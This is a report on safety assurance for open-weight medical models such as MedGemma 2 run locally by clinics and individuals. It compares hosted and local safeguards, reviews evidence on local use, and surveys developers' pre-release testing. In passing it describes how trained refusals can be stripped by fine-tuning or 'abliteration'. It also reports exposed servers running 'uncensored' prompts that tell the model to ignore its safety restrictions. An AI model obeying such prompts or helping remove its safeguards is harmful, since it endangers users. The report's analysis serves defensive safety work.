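# Safety assurance for open-weight AI models run on local hardware by clinics and individuals

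## What local deployment is and which safeguards it leaves out

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Local deployment means running such a model on hardware that the user or their organisation controls, from a phone or laptop to a hospital server. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the more familiar arrangement, the model runs on a company's servers and people use it through an app or a programming interface. Clinics and private individuals often choose local deployment to keep medical information on their own machines. They then take on work that the hosting company would otherwise do, such as filtering requests and answers, watching for misuse and repairing faults. Safety assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, based on evidence gathered before and during use. Whoever installs a local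 model becomes responsible for gathering much of that evidence.

### From a downloaded file to an answer

MedGemma 2, which Google released on 3 December 2026, is a current example. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as an open model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two sizes. The larger has 25.2 billion parameters and is meant for hospital servers and other local or private hosting. The smaller, E4B, runs on phones, tablets and laptops, including clinic workstations with no internet connection.

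The parameters, or weights, are numbers that the developer's software adjusts a little at a time during training so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. The clinic's download is mostly a very large file of these numbers, which is not a program. Whatever the model can reproduce about a medicine is spread across the weights, so the file has no list of drug interactions that a pharmacist could open and check.

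To get an answer, the clinic needs a runtime, a program such as Ollama, llama.cpp or LM Studio. The runtime loads the weights into the computer's memory and splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then uses the weights to calculate the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). It picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Faisal reports that Google lists 18.2 tokens per second for a compressed copy of E4B on a Pixel 11 Pro phone, so a 300-token answer would take about 16 seconds. Most set-ups pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

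The model rarely receives only the user's question. The runtime can put a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, before it. The sample code in Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, written for the previous version, uses "You are a helpful medical assistant." Whoever runs the model can replace that line with two pages of rules about emergencies and drug doses, or delete it. A clinic can also connect the model to its records. According to Faisal, MedGemma 2 can write database queries that fetch a patient's history, so a connected model's answer about medicines can draw on what the patient takes.

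A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. Hosted services commonly run one or more guard models alongside the main model. Some are free to download, but a runtime such as Ollama does not add one by default.

### Why clinics and individuals run models themselves

Most accounts give confidentiality as the first reason for running a model locally. Nahm, Yin and colleagues make this case for dermatology in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. Dermatologists photograph their patients, and a picture of a skin condition may show an identifiable body and reveal a sexually transmitted infection. The paper cites a British teledermatology platform that disclosed patients' photographs without proper authorisation in 2021. Nahm and colleagues acknowledge that hosted services can meet American health-privacy rules through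 a contract with the vendor, but the practice then depends on the vendor's data policies and prices. Local deployment removes the vendor, but Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* that a hospital still needs rules on internal access.

Nahm and colleagues estimate that a suitable workstation costs about $3,500 and a hosted subscription fit for clinical use costs $30 to $60 per user per month. Counting only hardware, a practice with four clinicians would recoup the price of the workstation in roughly 15 to 29 months. Nakamura and colleagues also count staffing, upgrades, electricity and space among the costs of local systems. In a small practice, the staff time needed to keep the machine running could easily cost more than the practice saves on subscriptions.

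A local model can run without an internet connection, which matters to rural clinics with poor connections and to any hospital that wants its tools to keep working during an outage. It also avoids the delay of sending each request to a distant server.

Perhaps the best reason for a clinic to run a model locally, though the least obvious, is that the model stays the same. Nahm and colleagues write that vendors update hosted models for a general audience and often withdraw versions within months, and that each change obliges a hospital to validate its tools again. A downloaded file changes only when somebody replaces it, so the tool stays as tested provided the clinic also keeps the runtime and its settings fixed. CareChronicle's *Full AI Communism* (2026), an opinion piece in a healthcare newsletter, overstates the case by calling the ability to run the approved model the one thing governance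 requires, since governance also requires somebody to notice when that model is wrong.

### One question through a hosted service

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. A good answer would include a warning that taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and advice to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking the ibuprofen.

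On a hosted service, the patient types the question into an app, usually while signed in to an account, and the app sends it to the company's servers. An input filter may check it there for signs of a forbidden or dangerous request, and it lets an ordinary health question through. The company's software adds its own system prompt, which the patient cannot see or edit, and the model writes an answer. An output filter may then check the answer before or while it appears on the screen.

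If the patient instead asked how much of a medicine it would take to die, more of these safeguards would apply. The model might refuse because it was trained to decline such requests. The filter might block the exchange, and the app might show a crisis line number regardless of what the model wrote.

After the model answers, the company may store the conversation for a period set by its policy or contract, and automated monitoring can search stored conversations for patterns of misuse. Staff can review flagged conversations and warn the user, or restrict or close the account. If users report that the service gives bad advice about warfarin, the company can investigate and then change the system prompt, the filters or the model for everybody at once. Services differ in how many of these safeguards they run. A hospital that buys access through a programming interface and builds its own app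 gets fewer of them, because some, such as crisis messages, are usually built into the app rather than supplied through the interface.

### The same question on a local installation

Now the patient's doctor has MedGemma 2 on the practice's workstation. Someone at the practice accepted Google's terms of use on Hugging Face, a website that distributes models, then downloaded the weights and opened them in a runtime. When the doctor types the question, the runtime adds any system prompt the practice wrote, and the model's answer appears on the screen. The text stays on the machine, and no one outside the practice knows the question was asked.

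| Safeguard | Hosted service | Local installation as downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Come with the weights | Come with the weights, unless someone has altered the model |
| Input and output filters | The company runs them around the model | None until the deployer adds a guard model or other filter |
| Usage monitoring | The company can search stored conversations for misuse | None; a history may sit on the disk, but nobody has the task of reading it |
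| Account action | The company can restrict or close an account | The developer has no user account to close |
| Crisis messages | The app can show a helpline whatever the model writes | Only what the model itself produces |
| Central correction | One change reaches every user | Corrected weights reach only those who download them |
| Incident handling | Company staff can receive reports and investigate | The deployer, if the deployer has set anything up |

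Of the safeguards in the table, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded model. Training built them into the weights, so the same file produces them on a laptop as on a company's server. They are part of the model's general behaviour, as is its tendency to recommend seeing a doctor. The other safeguards are software or staff at the company. The refusals are less secure on local hardware than on the server, because the person who holds the weights can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. Google advertises that freedom in *Accelerating AI development in healthcare*, where it tells developers that they can run its open health models wherever they like and fine-tune them, which means training them further on their own data.

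Of the safeguards lost in local deployment, central correction is the hardest to reconcile with the case for stable versions, because whatever protects a tested tool from unwanted changes also keeps out useful ones. If Google found next month that MedGemma 2 mishandles questions about warfarin, it could publish repaired weights and a notice, but the practice's copy would keep giving the old answer until someone there read the notice and acted on it.

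A clinic may use both local and hosted models. For example, Google's *MedGemma* developer page suggests using the local model to process private health data first and then send anonymised requests to a larger model on Google's servers. In such a system, the company's filters apply only to the part of the exchange that reaches them.

### What provider monitoring does not check

The hosted-service safeguards in the table do not necessarily include a check on medical accuracy. Filters and monitoring are designed mainly to detect misuse and signs of crisis. A confident but false statement that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin would most likely pass the output filter, because it contains no forbidden topic, threat or sign of distress.

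Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern hosted answers of this sort from ChatGPT. Sam Nelson, who was 19, died in May 2025 after combining Xanax, a prescription sedative, with alcohol and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom. His mother said that nothing had flagged the conversation, according to Deseret News (2026). Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening clot in the lungs. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

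These are allegations, and two cases cannot show how often such failures occur. The Nelson case is more troubling for anyone who relies on provider monitoring, because a teenager asking how to combine drugs is much closer to what a misuse filter is meant to catch. The Winters complaint describes a conversation that a filter would treat as an ordinary discussion of symptoms. A clinic that moves from a general hosted chatbot to a local model may therefore lose little protection against incorrect medical answers. It loses more in the handling of crises and deliberate misuse, and it no longer has a company that can receive complaints and change the system for everyone.

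### Three deployers and who sees a bad answer

How much those losses matter depends on who is running the model. A hospital with its own technical staff can rebuild much of what the hosted service supplied. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that hospitals log the user's identity, the time, the prompt, any documents the system retrieved and the output, noting that a local system allows more detailed records than many vendors offer. They also want a clinician to review text before it enters the patient's record. In a hospital that does both, the clinician sees the bad answer about warfarin first, and technical staff can later search the logs for similar answers and correct the system for every ward. A known weakness of this arrangement is that fluent text makes reviewers less watchful. As examples of errors they could miss, Nakamura and colleagues cite "left" written for "right" and milligrams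 confused with grams. They also suggest that a hospital without round-the-clock technical cover may be better off with a hosted system.

A small practice with one workstation usually has only the doctor to catch the error. If the doctor asked the question, they will probably recognise it, because every doctor learns the dangers of warfarin. But if the practice has put the model behind a chat window for patients, the patient may be the only person who reads the answer. Nakamura and colleagues describe visual tools that let clinicians build a chatbot on a local model without a programmer, but add that the organisation must design its own audit logs. A practice that hasn't done this may have no record of the chatbot's answers.

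At home, only the user can check the model's answer, and they probably asked because they did not know, so they are badly placed to spot a mistake. In *Build a Local Family Medical Companion (MedGemma 2)*, Shrivastava (2026) describes a Mac app he built because he did not want to upload his family's health records to a cloud chatbot. It runs MedGemma 2 through Ollama and works with the Wi-Fi turned off. Because he could write software, he was able to add his own version of one provider-side safeguard, an emergency check that uses fixed rules to scan each message for acute warning signs before it reaches the model. The rules allow for negation and the past tense, so "no chest pain" should not set off the alarm. A person who only installs a runtime and opens its chat window has no such check, and if the model's answer approves the ibuprofen, nobody else will know unless the user tells them.

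## What is known about who runs these models and for what

Nobody has counted the clinics and individuals who run language models on their own hardware, partly because a local model normally sends its developer nothing after the download. Safety testers need to know which models these users run, in what compressed form, and what they ask. The available evidence comes from download counts, traffic through a company that passes requests to hosted models, scans for computers that strangers can reach over the internet, and the logs and staff surveys of a few hospitals. All of these sources miss large groups of local users.

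### Downloads

Most studies of open-weight models start with data from Hugging Face, the website that distributed MedGemma 2 to the practice in the earlier example. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues analysed the site's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, so a program that fetches the same file repeatedly in one day adds only one to the total. The researchers excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads on the site.

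Automated downloads still distort the figures. For example, routine tests of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, download OPT-125M, a small, outdated model that hardly anybody uses. To reduce this distortion, the main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

The most important result for safety assurance is that many downloads come from repackagers, who compress or convert a released model and publish the new version. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. lmstudio-community, which supplies files for the LM Studio runtime, alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer. Someone who picks a model from LM Studio's list may therefore receive a file that the model's original developer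 did not make and may never have tested.

Longpre and colleagues warn that downloads do not measure deployment. A person may download a model, try it once and delete it. In a sample of the most popular models, only about 22% of downloads were for models that generate text. Many of the others were for models that produce images or help software search and sort documents. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the larger MedGemma 2.

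*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is more relevant to the models a clinic might use, because it tracks only about 1,500 prominent models that write text. These had been downloaded 2.04 billion times by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. About 75% of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on many laptops once compressed. The 2.04 billion total is not comparable with the 2.2 billion in the earlier study, because it counts every request for a model's files, including repeated requests by the same user.

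Hugging Face's download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. A hospital that downloads a model once and serves it to a thousand doctors adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the model every night adds hundreds in a year. The counts also miss people who get their models elsewhere, including many users of Ollama, which downloads from its own library by default.

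Hugging Face (2026) reports in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, but that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Testers could therefore cover a large share of downloads by examining a few hundred models. They would have to work quickly, though, because interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average. A clinic that has settled on one version may still be using it long after most downloaders and testers have moved on to other models.

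### Traffic through OpenRouter

Download counts don't show what people ask the models. The company OpenRouter has some of this information because it passes users' requests to hundreds of models on other companies' servers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens in *State of AI* (2025) and found that open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025.

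OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, using up to the first 1,000 characters of each, and gave the researchers the resulting categories but not the text of any request. The prompts came from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. Roleplay, which includes interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, and programming made up another 15 to 20%. Later OpenRouter data in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) also show open-weight use leaning towards programming and roleplay.

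These are shares of text, and a long roleplay session produces far more text than a question about a pill. The share of people who use open-weight models for roleplay could be much smaller than 52%. The roleplay category may also include some emotional support, since a lonely person who confides in an invented companion would probably be counted there. For open and closed models together, Aubakirova and colleagues found that health requests were unusually varied. They covered medical research, counselling, treatment and diagnosis, and no single subject exceeded 25% of health tokens.

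None of the OpenRouter traffic comes from local deployment, because a question typed into Ollama on a laptop never reaches OpenRouter. For safety assurance, the open-weight models in its data should be grouped with hosted services. The share of OpenRouter traffic going to models under 15 billion parameters fell, but Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people most often host these small models themselves, and that their total use may have grown.

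*The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a blog post from the software company Mozilla.ai, makes the same objection. It suggests that small models mostly do narrow jobs such as translation and summarising on the user's own device, but offers no measurements. Another reason not to apply OpenRouter's percentages to clinics and families is that users who accept a discount for letting a company classify their prompts have different priorities from those who run a model at home to keep medical records private.

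### Scans for exposed Ollama servers

By default, Ollama listens at the address 127.0.0.1, so it accepts requests only from the computer it is running on. If the owner changes that address to 0.0.0.0, Ollama accepts requests from any network the computer is connected to, which can include the internet if no router or firewall blocks them.

In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS (the research team of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys (a company that maps devices on the internet) report finding 175,108 reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Anyone who queries an exposed Ollama server can see which models are installed, so the scan provides direct evidence of what people have on their machines.

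Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size and appeared on 26% of hosts. Formats that store each weight in about 4 bits made up 72% of the compression formats observed, and 16-bit formats made up 19%. Because compression can change a model's answers, a developer's tests of the 16-bit original apply directly to only a minority of these copies.

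About 48% of hosts listed tool calling among their functions, meaning that the model can use other software, for example to search files or run code. The listing describes what an installed model supports, and the owner may not have connected any tools to it, so SentinelLABS probably reads too much into the figure when it interprets it as a sign that owners have set up their systems to take actions. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with a standard "uncensored" system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety restrictions. The true number is likely higher, since the scan could only detect prompts that the server disclosed.

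The scan finds only computers whose configuration exposes them to the internet, so the hosts are not a random sample of local users. It misses people who install Ollama and keep the default settings, hospitals whose servers are behind a firewall, and people who use LM Studio. Those who do appear may have wanted to reach a home computer from their phone, rented a cloud server, or copied a command from a guide without knowing what it did. Large cloud companies' networks held 32% of the hosts, and telecom and residential networks held another 32%. Many of the rest were on smaller commercial services or on networks that the researchers could not classify.

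Most hosts were also online only intermittently. The scan recorded 36% of them only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Home internet addresses can change, so the scan may have counted one computer as several hosts. The number exposed at any one time is much smaller than 175,108. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found 32,723 reachable Ollama servers on 4 July 2026, along with 1,221 running llama.cpp.

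Some findings are more likely than others to hold for local users in general. The most common 4-bit format ranked first on university, cloud and home networks, and anyone with limited memory has the same reason to choose it. The tool-calling figure is less likely to hold, because people often open a server to the network to connect other software. The scan did not collect conversations, so it does not show what owners ask their models.

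### Hospital logs and surveys

The most detailed record of local use comes from Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server. Staff open it inside the patient record, and it can use the patient's notes, medicines and test reports. After a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, the hospital offered it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations.

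| Main task | Pilot (482 conversations) | Hospital-wide (14,910 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising records | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or clinical decision support | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Most staff used the assistant to find, condense or write up information about a patient. These tasks carry different risks from answering a general medical question. For instance, if the assistant leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, the doctor may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Users averaged about 14 or 15 conversations each over five months, with fewer than 1.5 messages per conversation, so a typical conversation was a single question.

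The shares for diagnosis may be too low. To protect anonymity, the hospital's own model sorted the pilot's conversations using only their title and the user's first message. A doctor who asked for a summary and then for advice on treatment would count under summarising. Griot and colleagues acknowledge that conversations often changed purpose.

The logs also contain little information about whether the answers were right. Staff could rate any answer, but during the hospital-wide period they left only 190 ratings (90 positive and 100 negative), covering fewer than 1% of answers. People are more likely to rate an unusually good or bad answer, so the share of negative ratings cannot be used as an error rate.

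A survey at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, adds the views of administrators and researchers. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, surveyed staff roughly two months after the hospital introduced a local version of Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters. Of the 322 registered users, 91 completed the questionnaire.

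Respondents' use of the model varied by profession. Just over half of the administrators (21 of 40) used it to write correspondence, compared with 6 of 27 health care staff. Half of the 24 researchers used it to revise scientific papers. Health care staff were the main users of decision support, and 21 of the 27 used the model at least once a week. Twelve respondents complained of false answers, such as made-up references.

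Grünig and colleagues warn that keen early users were probably more likely to reply to their survey. The hospital also offered free research data storage to the three units that returned the most questionnaires, which may have appealed more to researchers than to ward staff. The survey had only 27 health care respondents, so it gives a rough list of uses but cannot show how common each one is.

China appears to have many more hospital installations, but the evidence about them is thinner. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements about DeepSeek, an open-weight Chinese model. By June 2025 they had found 58 deployments at 48 hospitals. Of these deployments, 37 were made within a month of the first. The hospitals described 37 of the 58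 as private deployments and did not specify the type for the rest.

Diagnosis was among the intended uses in 60% of these deployments, clinical documentation in 50%, appointments in 48%, and advice on treatment or medicines in 40%. In Brussels, decision support accounted for 11% of conversations, but that figure is not directly comparable because the Chinese figures come from announcements of what a system is for. A hospital may announce a diagnostic function that its doctors seldom use. More than half of the announcements did not name the version of DeepSeek, so an outside researcher could not test the same model.

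All of these institutions are large or prestigious, so their experience is a poor guide to a practice with one workstation and no technical staff. The Brussels server cost $400,000, though Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model on hardware costing less than $50,000. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare* lists local installations at several of China's highest-ranked hospitals and cautions that their methods may not suit most other hospitals.

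### Small practices and private users

No published survey appears to have counted small practices that run local models. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest evidence, a British survey of 1,004 general practitioners in January 2026. Of the respondents, 52% used generative AI in their clinical work. Of those users, 67% named ChatGPT, 46% the note-taking product Heidi Health and 24% Microsoft Copilot, all hosted services.

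The survey had no separate category for local models. A doctor running MedGemma on the practice's computer would probably have chosen "other". Seventy-three respondents chose it, but the examples given for that category are also hosted products. Among respondents in practices with up to 5,000 patients, 68% used no generative AI. Local deployment in small British practices is therefore probably rare, although the respondents were volunteers from one doctors' website and may not represent the profession.

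The results do not separate tools that a practice had approved from those that doctors had adopted on their own. Unapproved use of a local model would be especially hard to detect. An employer can check its network records for visits to ChatGPT, but those records would not show a doctor running LM Studio on a personal laptop.

For private individuals, the best evidence comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) read 134 posts and 2,270 comments, written from March 2023 to January 2025, for *Open AI in the Wild*. Like clinics, members valued privacy and a model that does not change without notice. They also liked that they could experiment without paying for each request. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted provider.

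Many members also wanted fewer restrictions. Members described the safety filters of hosted services as paternalistic and valued "uncensored" versions of open models, which they used for things such as horror stories and erotic roleplay. These users run models locally partly to avoid the provider's safeguards. One member used a local model in therapy work because patients' privacy ruled out a hosted service.

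Lee and colleagues studied people's reasons without trying to count them, and they chose the discussions with the most comments. Forum members are also enthusiasts who can usually cope with a difficult installation. A carer who follows a video guide to set up a model for questions about a relative's medicines may never post there. No survey appears to have measured how many people use local models for health questions or emotional support, so there is no basis for estimating how often someone in a crisis turns to one.

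### How local use could be measured

Research on clinicians could most easily begin with a survey. Blease and colleagues already survey British general practitioners every year and could add an answer option for a model that runs on the practice's own computer. The general public is harder to survey because local users are probably few. If one adult in a hundred ran a local model, a survey of 1,000 adults would find about ten, too few to reveal much about health use. Researchers would need a very large sample or a short screening question in an existing national survey.

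Programs that run models locally, such as Ollama, could also collect data from users who agree to share it. They could report the exact model file, its compression format and the number of requests, without sending any text. Mozilla.ai sells something similar. According to *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, people who send requests through the company's any-llm software can record them on a central platform even when the model runs on their own laptop. The post promotes the product but contains no results from it.

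Such reports would show which models people use and how heavily, but not what they use them for. To record that as well, a runtime could adapt OpenRouter's method by sorting prompts into categories on the user's own machine and sending only the monthly totals. Even these totals would be sensitive if they showed that one household had asked forty questions about addiction. People who chose a local model for confidentiality would be among the least likely to agree to send them, so health use would probably look rarer than it is.

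Only the conversations would show what people asked and whether the answers were safe. Some users might donate their chat histories, but these can include details about relatives who have not agreed to share them, and a clinic would need a lawful way to share patient information. Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. A hospital could do both internally and publish only the counts. To study conversations at home, researchers would have to ask one person at a time.

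## What developers test and disclose before releasing a model

Developers have to do most of their safety testing before clinics and individuals start using a model, and they know little more than outside researchers about who those users will be. A clinic therefore has to work out how far the developer's test results apply to its own installation.

### What a developer can and cannot know

Before release, a developer has the finished weights, plenty of computing power and the staff who trained the model. It can test the model on thousands of questions and have doctors or a second model grade the answers. For instance, Google could ask MedGemma 2 about warfarin and ibuprofen in two hundred phrasings, including brand names and misspellings, and count how often the answers omit the bleeding warning.

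The developer cannot know who will use the model or how they will set it up. The user may be a doctor typing in German at a practice that runs a 4-bit copy with a two-page system prompt of its own, or a patient at home with no system prompt at all. Testing every combination soon becomes unmanageable. Ten languages, four compression formats, five kinds of system prompt and six medical tasks make 1,200 set-ups. At 500 questions each, there would be 600,000 answers to grade.

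A company that hosts its own model can test the one system it intends to run, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer of an open-weight model has to consider a whole range of later variants. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

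*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation covers only the specific model the developer tested. Modified versions of a model that passes may fail, and no mechanism exists for checking them before people use them. A few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's trained refusals.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened even though the training data was ordinary and harmless. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that standard tests often miss such damage, so a clinic that fine-tuned MedGemma on its own letters could weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

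### Testing for deliberate misuse

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, so the most thorough pre-release tests measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes such a test of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. To make the model as dangerous as they could, OpenAI's researchers trained one copy for biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, using contests in which the model has to break into a computer system. They then compared these copies with other open and closed models.

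METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for two of the three kinds of severe risk that OpenAI tracks. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it. An appendix to OpenAI's model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, lists the recommendations that OpenAI implemented and those it did not.

The developers of Apertus, a multilingual model with public training data and code, make an "abliterated" copy of every candidate version, with the weights edited to suppress refusals, and test what the copy can do. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that staff also examine each candidate by hand and can block its release, and that independent testers get early access.

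Tests of how dangerous an expert could make a model have little relevance to an ordinary clinic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. A doctor who downloads the standard file wants to know whether the model's answers are correct and whether its refusals hold up in normal use, and these tests measure neither.

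Testing more capable models more heavily may also be the wrong approach for medicine. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the best closed ones, and a simplified evaluation for those well below them. This makes sense for biological weapons, because a weak model adds little to what an attacker already has. But a weak model probably makes more medical mistakes than a strong one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, and most of these models would get only the simplified evaluation.

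### What developers publish

In May 2026, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the broadest review of developers' testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) argues that existing practices suit closed models and fail to account for risks specific to open weights. It proposes four criteria for "proportional evaluation" and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

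The result reflects very badly on testing for the risks that openness adds. It is probably weaker evidence about medical accuracy, because a hosted model can also give a wrong answer about warfarin. A clinic cannot conclude from it that the 36 other families give worse advice than the one that passed.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 for five kinds of safeguard. They found no mention of training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or methods for tracing copies. The table shows the results for the other two safeguards in six of the families.

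| Model family | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Testing after deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section | No mention |

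"No mention" means only that the work doesn't appear in the documents; the developer may have done it without reporting it. The table also measures how much a developer wrote about a safeguard, which is a poor guide to how well it works. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this survey and the RAND review, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unconnected teams.

Of the five safeguards, staged release and tracing methods would help a clinic most. Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find faults before the weights spread, and tracing methods could help the clinic confirm which model a repackager's file came from. Resistance to tampering and tests after tampering are aimed mainly at misuse, and choosing training data for safety mostly means leaving out dangerous material.

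A developer's safety practices can change between versions. The documents for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. For GLM-5.3, in August 2026, the company first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues.

Even published safety scores can be hard to use. The developers of the OLMo 2 family of models disclose far more than most, but *EvalCards* (2025) reports that the documents for one version gave safety as a single average over six sets of test questions. An average of 90% could mean 90% on every set, or 98% on five and 50% on the sixth. A clinic would want to know about that low score if the sixth set dealt with false statements. The documents also contained no risk assessment or way to report a flaw.

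Health is a small part of most of this documentation. OpenAI's gpt-oss card is an exception, with a section on HealthBench, the company's own test of answers to health questions. HealthBench is more relevant to a clinic than a test of hacking, but a good score would not show how well the model summarises a patient's record.

Rules about use also vary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists both a standard open-source licence (Apache 2.0) and a separate usage policy for the model. It describes the model as customisable, so the clinic is responsible for choosing the system prompt, any added filters and who sees the answers. Tse and colleagues note that people who upload altered versions of a model do not reliably carry over the original's conditions.

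Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have each released a guard model that deployers can add, according to Casper and colleagues. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues criticised the French developer Mistral for offering only a framework for moderating inputs, without further testing of what its models could do. Mistral has since released Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

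*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety card that would list the earlier models and machine-written data used to develop a new model. The card would help a clinic see whether its chosen model had learned from another model's answers and may therefore repeat that model's mistakes. The clinic would also need to know which languages, compression formats and medical tasks the developer tested.

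### Who should test for clinical use

People disagree about how far a developer should go in testing uses that other people will choose. The case for asking more of developers is partly that they have more skill and money than clinics do, and partly that larger tests are more likely to catch rare errors. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 answers. A clinic that tries 100 questions has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, chance of seeing the error. A developer that tries 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. If a thousand clinics each tried the same 100 questions, together they would learn little more than the first one did.

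Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. They are concerned mainly with weapons and cyberattacks, but their reasoning partly applies to medicine, because the developer is the last party that can correct every copy at once.

The likely medical uses of a model are fairly predictable, even when it was built for general use. Staff at the Brussels hospital mostly used their assistant to find, summarise and write up information, and 4-bit formats were by far the most common on exposed Ollama servers. Alibaba could therefore test a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 on summaries of invented patient records without knowing which clinics would use it. The usual objection is that a general model has no single use to test for, so testing should fall to whoever picks the use. Alibaba did not build Qwen3 for hospitals, and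 if it owed them a clinical test, it might owe farmers and lawyers tests too. This objection is weak for MedGemma, since Google chose the medical field itself.

Developers cannot test for every problem that could arise where a model is used. A hospital may use "MS" for morphine sulphate in one department and multiple sclerosis in another. A developer's 5,000 test questions could miss this, but testing the model on thirty of the hospital's own notes might reveal it. Developers also have a commercial interest in good results, and Casper and colleagues say companies have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open models.

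Outsiders could do some of the testing. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. But Tse and colleagues caution that this benefit depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. According to Casper and colleagues, some developers' terms also discourage good-faith safety testing.

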